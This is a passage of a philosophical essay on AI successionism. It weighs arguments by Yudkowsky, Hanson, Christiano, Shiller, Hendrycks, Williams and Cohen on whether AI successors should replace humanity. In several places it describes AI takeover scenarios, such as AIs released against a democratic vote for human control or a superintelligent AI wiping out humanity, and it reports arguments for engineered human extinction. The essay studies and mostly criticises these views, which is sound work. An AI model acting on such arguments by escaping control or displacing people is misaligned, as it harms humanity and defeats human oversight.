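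People who hope to become the successors themselves may think this list doesn't apply to them, since they would bring their consciousness and love of music with them. There seem to be many such people. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to Vox's use of "AI successionism" because it hides how many technologists want posthumans to replace us but insist that these be transformed versions of ourselves. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. Humans have never merged with their tools, even though surgeons could, for example, implant a sword in someone's arm. Merging with an AI would require new wiring in every part of a person's brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still theirs. Merging would also offer little advantage for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and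 a program playing together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Even if the AIs have everything on his list, something still bothers Alexander. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth, where the aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He thinks even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back. He thinks this is because people have basic rights to life, liberty and property, and aliens who violate them are not as superior as they think. He would be much more willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

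A mind that respected people's lives and liberty as much as Alexander asks might not want to take our place, at least while some of us wished to keep it, so the worthiest candidates could be the ones who would decline.

### How much must successors inherit from us?

Anyone who draws up such a list uses human standards, and Yudkowsky thinks this is unavoidable. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail, along with what he calls our metamorals, the standards by which we criticize and revise those values.

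He argues for this by leaving out one piece at a time. A mind with nearly all our values except our dislike of boredom might work out the best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might enjoy all the feelings we enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel the thrill of scientific discovery over and over without discovering anything. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Each of these minds shares most of our values, yet each future is close to worthless by our standards.

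Yudkowsky does not require successors to have human bodies, and here too he wants to leave room for moral growth. But telling an improvement from a random change requires a standard, and the only one we have is in human brains. A mind without that standard would change without discovering a higher morality, and almost all of its possible changes would look to us like noise. A succession would pass this test if the machines' morality developed from ours roughly as we hope our grandchildren's will, even if no *Homo sapiens* remained.

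The examples show that losing certain single values would be a disaster, but they don't show that this is true of every value. A future without music would be poorer than ours, but it could still be wonderful. Some of the most important values might also arise easily. For example, many kinds of creatures that have to live and work together might develop something like fairness. A dislike of boredom seems less likely to arise, because a machine that learns by trial and error has reason to try new things only until it knows which action brings the most reward.

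Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks this standard asks too much of any descendants. He points out that values have always drifted from one generation to the next, and that our distant ancestors would find many of ours strange or repellent. Even if nobody built a superintelligent AI, our biological descendants would eventually differ from us just as much. Hanson regards AIs as another sort of descendant. They would inherit a lot from us, because people will build them to fit into human society and they will learn from human culture. He relies on law more than on shared values to keep the peace between old minds and new ones, as it does today among people who want very different things.

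Hanson thinks a succession could go well even if we would dislike much of what the successors did with the galaxy. Roughly, it would be enough for the new minds to grow out of our civilization and flourish, while the older minds kept their lives and property. In recent years he has worried that modern cultures are drifting towards habits that will make them die out. But preventing all drift would require a government strong enough to control everyone's culture forever, and he thinks that would be worse.

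Hanson is right that people who fear strange values in machines should think harder about strange values in their great-great-grandchildren. But his comparison is less reassuring about how fast and how far values could change. Human values have changed a lot since the Stone Age, but human brains have changed rather little, so a Stone Age mother and a modern one would recognize each other's love for their children. A machine might have nothing in common with either of them. Learning from human culture does not guarantee much, because a machine could know what people value without valuing it, just as a successful con artist knows what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

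Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between these two in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He thinks we might be glad to see an unaligned AI, meaning one whose preferences are not ours, flourish on its own terms. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. If an aligned future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to create a future at least nine-tenths as good as one that fully reflects our own preferences.

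This is a high bar, and Christiano was very unsure how many unaligned AIs could clear it. If forced to guess, he would expect their flourishing to recover about a quarter of the value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI, but he said further thought might move that figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent. He distrusted the comparison with children on which Moravec and Sutton rely, and thought it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies. Where optimists picture our artificial children spreading through the universe and making some alien kind of art, he said, we could equally well picture an automated PepsiCo pursuing some alien kind of profit.

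Yudkowsky and Christiano both care about where the successors' values end up, while a newer proposal puts more weight on how the successors think. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This would appeal to someone who thinks our present values are badly mistaken and does not want to impose them on the whole future. But reflection has to start from some set of values, and two equally careful thinkers who start from different ones may end up far apart. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has extended the fragility argument to human beings on these grounds. People would therefore still have to decide what kind of reflection the AIs should do, which is again a question about Yudkowsky's metamorals.

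Some people would not accept any of these tests, because they care where successors come from and not only what they are like. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery is happy for humanity to evolve into something else, as our ancestors did. But she asks us to imagine chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and very moral, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. She thinks the chimpanzees would have reason to object, however good the llamas were. She would rather have our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they did it more slowly and with less total well-being. If human extinction is close to inevitable, however, she thinks a worthy AI successor is worth trying to build.

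### Successors as insurance

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), published in *Philosophy & Technology*, proposes keeping artificial successors as insurance for that exceptional case. Lavazza and Vilaça start from the claim that humans have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings and ought to be preserved, so they are not successionists in Page's sense. But climate change or an incurable virus might one day bring humanity to the edge of extinction, and they suggest thinking in advance about a successor that could preserve our value and hand it on. One option is a humanoid robot that learns by imitation to reproduce our most important characteristics.

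In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether creating such beings would create any value. This is a hard question for Lavazza and Vilaça because they say that humans are valuable partly because we are sentient. A robot might copy everything we do without feeling anything, and it would then lack one of the things that make us worth preserving.

In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler disputes another of Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestions, that a superintelligent AI which had wiped us out might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. In the usual disaster scenarios, people design the AI as a tool, and it pursues its assigned goal in a perverse way, for instance by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure more quickly. Nobody would have designed such a machine to have value of its own, so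 it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want.

In their reply to the commentaries, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) narrow the case to an Earth on which no carbon-based life can survive. They propose that engineers give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and teach it to behave in typically human ways, rather than upload human minds, which they consider very difficult. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite tests by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, who gave chatbots a personality questionnaire and had them play games that measure traits such as generosity and trust. GPT-4's answers mostly fell within the human range, and where they differed, they tended to be more cooperative. On Glannon's point, Lavazza and Vilaça grant that many people plausibly connect intrinsic value with sentience, but say that successors without sentience may still have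 instrumental value.

Instrumental value means usefulness to someone or for something. A robot that felt nothing could be very useful if it kept frozen embryos safe until the Earth recovered, or preserved our books until other conscious beings arrived. If no such beings ever came, preserving the books would be useful to no one. The tests of chatbots don't help here because they measure what a system does, and Glannon worried about whether it would feel anything.

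Still, the case for insurance is much stronger than the general case for succession. If the alternative is an empty planet, people have little to lose by leaving something behind, and a small chance that it is conscious may be better than none. But they would have to consider whether its life might be miserable, because a universe with nobody in it is better than one full of suffering machines. The plan is also dangerous because people would have to build the successors before the disaster, and machines that can run a civilization without us could push us aside.

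### Consciousness and the step that cannot be undone

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants the successors to be conscious, so it matters a great deal whether anyone could tell if they were. When we judge that another person is in pain, we rely on what they say and do, but also on their having a body and brain like ours. Each of us knows what pain is like and has no reason to think we are exceptional. We can't rely on that similarity with a machine. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. Whether that matters depends on why consciousness and brain waves go together in humans, which nobody knows.

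An AI's reports of its feelings are also weaker evidence than a person's. An AI trained on billions of pages of human writing, including many descriptions of grief, toothache and the smell of coffee, could describe these experiences convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Its denials would be no better evidence, since a company can train its system to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them.

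The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test meant to avoid this difficulty. Engineers would keep an AI away from everything people have said about consciousness and the mind, then see whether it came up with such ideas by itself, for example by finding it natural to imagine leaving its body. Passing would be impressive, but failing would prove little, because a cow would also fail and cows are very probably conscious. The test would also be hard to run on the kind of successor that Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind, which gets its whole character by imitating us.

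Someone who replaced their own brain piece by piece, as Minsky imagined, could not settle the matter by telling the rest of us how it felt. If each new part did exactly the same job as the old one, the person would say that nothing had changed, even if their experience had faded away halfway through, because the parts that produce their speech would be getting the same signals as before.

People could make a serious mistake by treating conscious machines as tools, or by giving way to machines that feel nothing. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, reports that scientists increasingly take seriously the idea that AI systems might soon be sentient, and considers whether their interests could together outweigh ours. If so, treating them as tools might be a great wrong. But people who did this could stop and make amends to the machines that remained,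 while nobody could make amends if humanity had died out in favour of machines that felt nothing.

Suppose that a future with humans in charge is worth 1, one with conscious successors in our place is worth 10, and one with unconscious successors is worth nothing. If there is a one-half chance that the successors would be conscious, replacing humanity today is worth 5 on average, compared with 1 for never doing so. But people could also wait until they knew, and give way only if the successors were conscious. That would be worth 10 half the time and 1 the other half, or 5.5 on average. Waiting is therefore the best choice if the delay reduces this average by less than 0.5.

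The numbers are made up, and many philosophers would deny that anyone can measure whole civilizations on one scale. But even when the calculation assumes, in successionists' favor, that their future might be ten times as good as ours, waiting is still the better choice. A few centuries would be a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years. Successionists could answer that humanity might destroy itself in the meantime, or that someone less careful might build a worse successor first. Those risks are real, and if they were large enough, they could justify going ahead without certainty.

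Waiting also helps only if there is something to learn. If no one ever develops a science of consciousness that can identify which machines feel, people will face the same gamble in a thousand years that they face now. Even then, they could take a middle course, letting the machines settle other stars while humans kept the Earth, so that if the machines felt nothing, there would still be somebody to whom things mattered.

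## Does impartial concern for well-being require replacement?

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller argues that we would have a strong moral reason to leave the planet to machines if engineers could prove that the machines were conscious and would live much better lives than ours. His argument relies on impartial concern for well-being, which means caring how well lives go without caring whose lives they are. It does not depend on machines being our offspring or on succession being inevitable.

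### Shiller's argument

Shiller begins with two assumptions about technology. The first is that engineers will be able to make minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including the ability to fall in love, write novels and wonder about the nature of reality. He admits that he can't properly defend the claim that such minds would be conscious. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults. Evolution shaped us for survival rather than happiness, so we grow old, get ill, want things we cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. Engineers would not need to copy these faults.

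The moral part of the argument starts from what Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own lives if doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us, even if our choice also affects who those generations will be. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. If a country goes on burning coal, people will move to different places, meet different partners and have different children. The people who later suffer the resulting floods would not have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, they cannot say that the coal made them worse off, but most of us still think it was wrong to burn it.

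Shiller then reverses the principle. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, again even if it changes who will exist. He argues that human lives are far from ideal, and that the land, energy and materials that keep people alive could support artificial creatures with better lives. His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals too, since wild animals often live in desperation.

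Shiller compares his principle with one from medical ethics. Julian Savulescu's *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) argues that people should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was thinking of selection based on genetic information, but Shiller sees no moral difference between choosing among possible human children and choosing between a human child and an artificial one. He still needs his own principle because the reasons for replacement come from the benefits to all later generations, which would keep adding up in a lasting utopia.

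The step from genes to machines is larger than Shiller makes it seem. Savulescu and Guy Kahane later described procreative beneficence as a reason that applies to couples who have decided to have a child, and a couple who want a human child have not set out to create whichever being would be happiest. Being made of silicon may make no difference to how we should treat someone. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that our duties to an AI that was like us in every morally relevant respect would not be appreciably weaker because it was not human. But a reason to treat such beings well if we create them is not a reason to create them instead of children.

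The extinction Shiller has in mind is a voluntary phasing out, in which a generation has artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation is much smaller than the one before. He rules out forcing replacement on people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial children for company. He says that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and he does not claim that anyone should be barred from having human children.

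If people kept to these limits, humanity might well survive. Even if only one couple in a hundred went on having human children, their descendants could become numerous again, and nobody would be entitled to stop them. Shiller's proposal would lead to terminal extinction only if nearly everyone agreed with him, generation after generation.

### Imperfection, diversity and what machines could not replace

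Some people would say our imperfections are part of what makes life good, because an achievement means little if nobody could have failed. Shiller accepts that obstacles can improve a life, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the right number of them. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If a short life or a series of failed romances were good for someone, engineers could design creatures to have them.

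This seems right about cancer. But a designer who gave a creature a gambling problem for its own good would be responsible for the creature's misery in a way that no parent is responsible for evolution. We might think the creature had a grievance against its maker even if its life was better overall.

Another objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do, and deserve preservation for that reason. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be much more varied than we are, and that humans have been terrible for natural diversity. It might also be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more interesting. If a species does matter in itself, he says, a token number of humans in small communities would probably be enough. This is a large concession, because our species would survive in those communities.

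Shiller grants that we might have some other value that machines could not replace, though he can't think of a convincing candidate. Machines by definition could not be natural, in the sense of being products of undirected forces, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to treat naturalness as our most important virtue. The philosopher Richard Kraut also starts from beneficence but reaches the opposite conclusion. Murphy (2016) reports in *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?* that Kraut thinks we should people the future with human beings for as long as the universe permits, because the goods available in human lives are so compelling. Shiller could agree that these goods are compelling and reply that artificial lives would contain more of them. To counter that reply, Kraut would need to identify a good that only humans can have.

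### Ten billion humans or a hundred billion machines

The strength of the case for replacement depends on how we compare populations of different sizes. Suppose that 10 billion humans are alive now, each with a well-being of 50. After they die, their planet could support either another 10 billion humans at 50 or 100 billion artificial beings at 80. If humanity ends with the people now alive, each of them loses 10 points of well-being.

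On the total view, the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The next humans would add 500 billion units. The artificial beings would add 8,000 billion, but the last humans would lose 100 billion, so replacement would add 7,900 billion, almost sixteen times as much.

Someone who holds the average view cares about the average well-being of everyone who lives. If humans carry on, this is 50. If they give way, 10 billion people have 40 and 100 billion artificial beings have 80, for an average of about 76, so the average view also favors replacement. The total and average views give different answers when the new lives are worse than ours. If the artificial beings had only 40 each, the total view would still favor replacement, by 4,400 billion to 500 billion, but the average would fall to 40, so the average view would favor humans staying.

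On a person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count. The simplest version counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Here, those are the 10 billion people now alive, who would together lose 100 billion units if they were replaced. The artificial beings would lose nothing if nobody made them. In *Genethics*, Heyd (1992) is sceptical of attempts to extend ethical theory to what philosophers call genesis choices, in which we decide who will exist at all.

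This view gives the living some protection but humanity very little, because the human grandchildren who would never be born do not count either. If the machines were such good company that each of the last humans gained 1 instead of losing 10, replacement would be an improvement. The simple view also gives us no reason to worry about the people in the coal example, since none of them would exist without the coal. Shiller considers the position that we owe little to future generations interesting but extreme, and says that few philosophers hold it.

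The calculation so far depends on the machines having well-being. If there is only a probability *p* that they do, the expected total from replacement is (8,000*p* − 100) billion. This is more than the 500 billion from human descendants whenever *p* is above 600/8,000, or 7.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, replacement has the higher expected total, 700 billion compared with 500 billion, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that it would leave a planet on which nobody felt anything. If the promised population were a trillion artificial beings instead of 100 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.75 per cent.

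### An argument for replacement, or against the total view?

Someone confident of the total view can accept this result. We often think it reasonable to spend money on a small chance of a great benefit, as when a government funds medical research that will probably fail. If 8,000 billion units of well-being are at stake, a 10 per cent chance of them is worth a lot, and our reluctance might come from fear or from difficulty grasping large numbers.

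Others are more certain that it would be wrong to stake everyone's descendants on a one in ten chance than they are of any theory about adding up well-being. They can use the same calculation to reject the total view. Both responses are consistent, because a valid argument shows only that we cannot accept its premises and deny its conclusion. Shiller himself says readers may treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its assumptions by showing what they lead to.

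AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) takes this second course. The essay attacks utilitarianism, by which it means the theory that we should maximize total well-being, and argues that sentient AIs could become real "utility monsters". The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined these as beings that get so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. The essay also cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false, since a true theory can still be dangerous when people who build AI act on it.

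However, rejecting the total view would not be enough to refute Shiller's argument. He deliberately avoids saying why we should care about future generations, and in the invented example the average view also favours replacement. He is also more protective of the living than the total view is. Suppose replacement took all 50 units of well-being from each of the last humans. The total would still be 7,500 billion, so the total view would still strongly favour replacement. A utilitarian might oppose killing them because of the fear and war it could cause, but anyone who thinks it would be wrong even if it caused neither must think that something besides total well-being matters, such as a right to life.

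### Is failing to benefit the future like harming it?

A critic could accept the principle against harming future generations and reject the one about benefiting them. Shiller thinks it is hard to justify treating the two differently. One possible justification is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which he calls "highly suspect". Another is the idea that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. This doesn't work well when our choices determine who will exist, because we don't lower any particular person's well-being. A rule against lowering well-being can then only mean that we should not choose a worse future over a better one, which implies that we should choose the better one.

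Shiller also points out that most important policies do some good and some harm to people in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. But this shows only that benefits can make up for harms. The prospect of a cure can justify the pain of an operation without obliging the surgeon to look for more patients.

His critics do better to defend the distinction between doing and allowing. The people in the floods suffer from something their ancestors did to the world. If humanity carries on, future people will also suffer from things such as cancer and old age, but we would not have caused these in the same way, and it would be strange for someone to complain that a machine should have lived in their place. On this account, we can condemn pollution without welcoming replacement. But Ben Bradley argues in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2013) that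 a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting is difficult to defend, and that we cannot easily say we have a strong reason to avoid creating miserable people but no strong reason to create happy ones.

Even if harming and benefiting are on a par, Shiller's principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that all human life will end in a catastrophe thirty days after we die. He thinks this would make many of our activities seem pointless, such as spending decades looking for a cancer cure that nobody would be left to need. If the last humans felt this way, they could lose much more than 10 units each.

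Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks that machines could prevent this loss. He imagines that the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings who share something like our values, and that a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after our deaths. He expects this to upset us about as much as Scheffler's original story does. That reaction would suggest that such beings could carry on what we care about. But Danaher thinks it very important that they not differ drastically from us, and that their abilities fall within or slightly beyond the normal human range. Shiller's argument favors creatures designed to be happier than we are, and the more engineers redesign them for that purpose, the less the last humans may feel that anyone is continuing their work.

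### Could we improve humans instead?

If the trouble with human lives is illness, ageing and cruelty, medicine might eventually deal with all three. Shiller replies to this objection that building new creatures will probably be easier than repairing old ones. Our bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix, and changing one trait can cause worse problems elsewhere. Danaher makes a similar point about enhancing people. Any new part has to work with a complicated body that we do not fully understand, and experiments can hurt their subjects. He also thinks that human offspring engineered enough to remove our frailties would in effect be artificial anyway.

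These replies depend on a forecast about two technologies that don't yet exist. Shiller wrote that progress towards AI was much faster than progress in curing our psychological problems. That is a reason to expect capable machines before such cures, but it doesn't show that the machines would be happy. An engineer who wanted to build a being with a well-being of 80 would need to understand what makes a life go well, and much of that knowledge might help humans too.

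Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short reply to Shiller, argues that humans have always improved themselves artificially. It counts language and writing as artificial because people have to learn them, unlike breathing. These examples don't show how far such improvement can go, but they do show that large improvements, such as literacy, can leave the people they benefit in existence.

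On the total view, however, improving humans would change little. If the next 10 billion people had a well-being of 80 instead of 50, they would add 800 billion units, still only about a tenth of what replacement offers. Most of replacement's advantage comes from the number of artificial beings, and Shiller's last reply is that humans need a lot of food, space and farmland. On the average view, by contrast, replacement would gain little if later generations of humans and machines both had a well-being of 80, because the averages for the two futures would converge over time.

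### Is there room for both?

Shiller says that our resources are finite and could go either to humans or to better-off machines. This is reasonable on Earth, because land that feeds people cannot also be covered with solar panels and computers. But the successors that Faggella and Shiller describe might not need our planet, since machines could reach other stars much more easily than we could.

Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, consider the possibility that some digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human. They warn that failing to respect these minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, they describe a compromise that gives such minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. The essay compares this to keeping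 humans in a terrarium.

A small share of the available resources might still keep humans very comfortable. Suppose, in the invented example, that the machines could use ten thousand times the resources of our planet. Humans could then keep the whole planet as their 0.01 per cent. Leaving it to them would lower total well-being by 7,400 billion units, out of a possible 80 million billion. A strict believer in the total view would still want those units, because their value doesn't depend on the size of the total. But Shiller asks us to act only where we can *greatly* improve the well-being of future generations, and an improvement of less than a hundredth of one per cent is hardly great in proportion.

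In practice, people may not be able to arrange such a neat division. An AI Frontiers essay describes a hypothetical democratic vote to keep AIs under human control. A utilitarian who thought that human control would deprive the universe of a vast amount of happiness might be tempted to release AIs that could take over, accepting some risk of human extinction. The essay is right that plenty of room in space would not prevent this conflict, which is about who has power on Earth. But here the choice between humans and machines comes from politics and risk, whereas Shiller bases it on a shortage of land and energy.

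### Eigenism and connected well-being

A different way to resist replacement is to give up the idea that everyone's well-being counts equally. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should add up everyone's well-being after multiplying each being's share by how closely that being is connected to the agent:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Here *w* is a being's well-being. The connectedness *c* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the being carries of the agent's "pattern", which includes memories, values, relationships and shared projects. An egoist gives a *c* of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian gives 1 to everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie between these two views, so a parent may save their own child from a fire rather than two strangers. Communities also have patterns, which include laws, trust and local history, so he thinks the mayor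 of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to buy a supercomputer that turned electricity into bliss.

Hendrycks calculates connectedness with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented for dividing credit among contributors to a shared result. If a thousand beings carry the same memory, each gets a thousandth of the credit for it, so making more copies of a mind adds nothing. Hendrycks uses this to answer what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

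In an appendix, he imagines *M* barely happy strangers joining a community of *N* flourishing people. The strangers carry only the generic part of the community's pattern, such as a common language. If this part makes up a fraction *g* of the whole, the arrival of the strangers changes the community's total by roughly

*M*/(*N* + *M*) × *g* × (*w* of the strangers − *w* of the community).

The strangers are less happy than the people they join, so the change is negative however many of them arrive.

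This is a good answer to a proposal to replace us with trillions of barely contented AIs, but Shiller's successors would be happier than we are. In the invented example, the last bracket is 80 − 50, so the change is positive and adding them would be an improvement.

Replacement would also destroy whatever only humans carried. Suppose that humans with well-being of 50 would carry all of the community's pattern, for a total of 50. If successors with well-being of 80 inherited a fifth of it, their total would be only 16, and an eigenist would refuse to be replaced. If they inherited more than five-eighths, their total would exceed 50, and an eigenist should agree. Hendrycks says connectedness fades as information passes between generations, so this threshold falls over time. If our own distant descendants would carry only half the pattern, successors would need just over five-sixteenths. Eigenism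 therefore gives strong grounds for refusing replacement by successors who share little of our pattern, but much weaker grounds for refusing heirs like those Moravec imagined, who would preserve our culture and might enjoy it more than we do.

Hendrycks wants to avoid replacement of either kind. He would restrict the autonomy of AIs until they become part of human society, and he notes that a living person normally carries more of their own pattern than anything else does. These points give more support to protecting people now alive than to the claim that the generation after next should be human.

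Discounting similar lives is also a limited safeguard. *Replication Ethics* (2017) observes that it may help with the Repugnant Conclusion but strengthens the case for feeding Nozick's utility monster, because humans resemble one another and the monster is unique. Hendrycks can avoid this only because he also requires connection, so a monster with no ties to us counts for almost nothing, however unusual it is. A lonely, unfamiliar creature in terrible pain would also count for almost nothing. He says that low connectedness is not zero, so enough suffering could still outweigh it, but many people would deny that a creature's pain matters less because it has nothing in common with them.

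The weighting applies to machines too. Hendrycks says a powerful AI with no particular ties to any human could destroy us without losing any part of itself. He therefore wants AIs to build long, private histories with individual people, so that an AI that harmed its human companions would be harming part of what it cares about as its own.

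## Is preferring humanity a prejudice?

Hendrycks thinks it is acceptable to care more about beings we are connected to, as most of us do about our families. But preferring a whole species seems harder to defend. Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist", which implies that favouring humans is the same kind of prejudice as favouring white people or men. If that is fair, much of the resistance to succession is a kind of bigotry, and the fact that nearly everyone shares it does not excuse it.

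### What the charge would establish

The philosopher Peter Singer usually makes the charge of speciesism on behalf of animals. He agrees that killing a human is normally more serious than killing another animal, but he thinks the reason must be something like self-awareness, rationality or a moral sense. He thinks we should judge each individual by whether it has such qualities, not by its species. By that standard, a machine that had them would have as good a claim to life as any of us.

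This is a strong argument for treating such machines well, but it doesn't show that humans should make room for them. People who reject racism do not conclude that one race should die out so that a happier one can use its land. To reach that conclusion about humans and machines, a successionist also needs a principle like Shiller's, which favours whoever would live best. The charge of prejudice still matters, because if it is right, people who resist Shiller's principle cannot object only that the successors would not be human.

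### Williams and the benevolent invaders

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* that people who favour humans need not believe that humans matter more to the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter more or less. In his view, humans are more important *to us*, which he finds hardly surprising.

Williams thinks that critics of speciesism are often the ones relying on a cosmic scale of importance. They may say that rationality and self-awareness matter but being human does not. If they mean that we admire these qualities, they are right, but we also care whether someone is human. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental powers. If the critics mean that a universe with more rationality is better, whatever anyone thinks of it, they have brought back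 the cosmic scale.

Williams also thinks racism works differently from a preference for humans. Racists who had to justify keeping black people from voting rarely gave race alone as their reason. They claimed that black people lacked intelligence or good character, which was false and helped keep the racists in power. People openly offer "It's a human being" as a reason, usually without relying on a further claim about language or technology. Williams admits this doesn't settle the matter, since a critic could say the prejudice is so deep that we can't even invent excuses for it.

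Utilitarians often try to correct for bias by imagining an observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that being this observer for even a few seconds would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who truly felt all that suffering would destroy the planet to end it. In his view, we care more about some suffering than other suffering because we could not live or stay sane otherwise.

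This argument is less damaging to Shiller than it might seem. Williams deliberately uses the simplest version of the observer, who wants only to reduce suffering. An observer who also cared about happiness would have a reason to leave the planet alone. A utilitarian can also say that the observer is a device for working out what would be best, and that nobody has to share its feelings, just as an accountant can add up a company's debts without worrying about each one.

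Williams also says that sympathy for other creatures is part of being humane, and that we can extend it a long way. Someone who agreed with everything in his essay could still campaign for the rights of conscious machines.

Machines that could argue with us would raise a new question, though. Williams points out that no other animal can ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. To see what might change, he imagines visitors from another planet who are intelligent, reasonable and kind. They have been far more successful than us at running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much self-assertion by a species or a culture causes instability. They therefore propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

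Some humans would collaborate with the visitors, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species, which resembles the loyalty of people who defend their culture against assimilation. He says the idea is easy to overlook because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

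Williams then imagines that the visitors, knowing our history, decide that we can't be reformed and that things will never improve here "until we are removed". He does not say that they would be right, but collaborators who accept only principles that every rational being could share might agree with them. If the collaborators hesitated, they could not be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

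The trouble is that members of any group can ask this question, including a ruling class about to lose its privileges. Williams knows that group loyalty often comes with violence and with lies about outsiders. He shows that loyalty to humanity is a coherent ethical idea, but he doesn't say how much it should count against, for example, the freedom of a conscious machine. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several complaints from Julian Savulescu, including that he underestimates how much preferring humanity resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If internalism is true, a person who feels no loyalty to humanity may have no reason of this kind to join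 the resisters.

Williams's argument is most useful against the claim that we would have to accept violent displacement, or rule by wiser minds, if those minds could prove that the world would be better for it. It applies less to a voluntary phasing out of humanity, since people who left the world to machines they loved might not feel that they had changed sides. In a gradual transformation, there might be no other side to join. Williams also leaves room for peace without succession. He imagines perfectly benevolent visitors who would like to live rather closely with us, but whose faces seem to be seething with worms. Two species with the same moral principles can still be unable to live together, so the best they can do may be to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance.

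### Cohen and the better statue

The left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for keeping humanity that does not depend on taking its side. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that the sculptor made it from a unique material and later realized that the same material could have made a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be even more beautiful. He can still destroy *David* to make *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone, because we do not really value a beautiful thing if we would destroy it whenever its materials could give us a little more beauty.

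Cohen thinks a thing can deserve this protection because it is valuable as the particular thing it is, as *David* may be, or because of its relation to somebody. A bride, for example, may keep a plain wedding dress because of its connection to her, even when she could have a finer one. Cohen applies both ideas to human beings, holding that we have one reason to preserve them because they have a certain form of value, and another because "they are us".

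This lets Cohen accept the complaint that there is nothing special about the traits blind evolution happened to give us, and still want to preserve them. If evolution had made us very different, he would have wanted to preserve that nature instead. He writes that even if genetic engineers could eliminate envy, he would not want to lose all our bad features, partly because they help make us the creatures we cherish. Shiller's successors would have none of our faults, so they are a poor substitute for what Cohen wants to keep.

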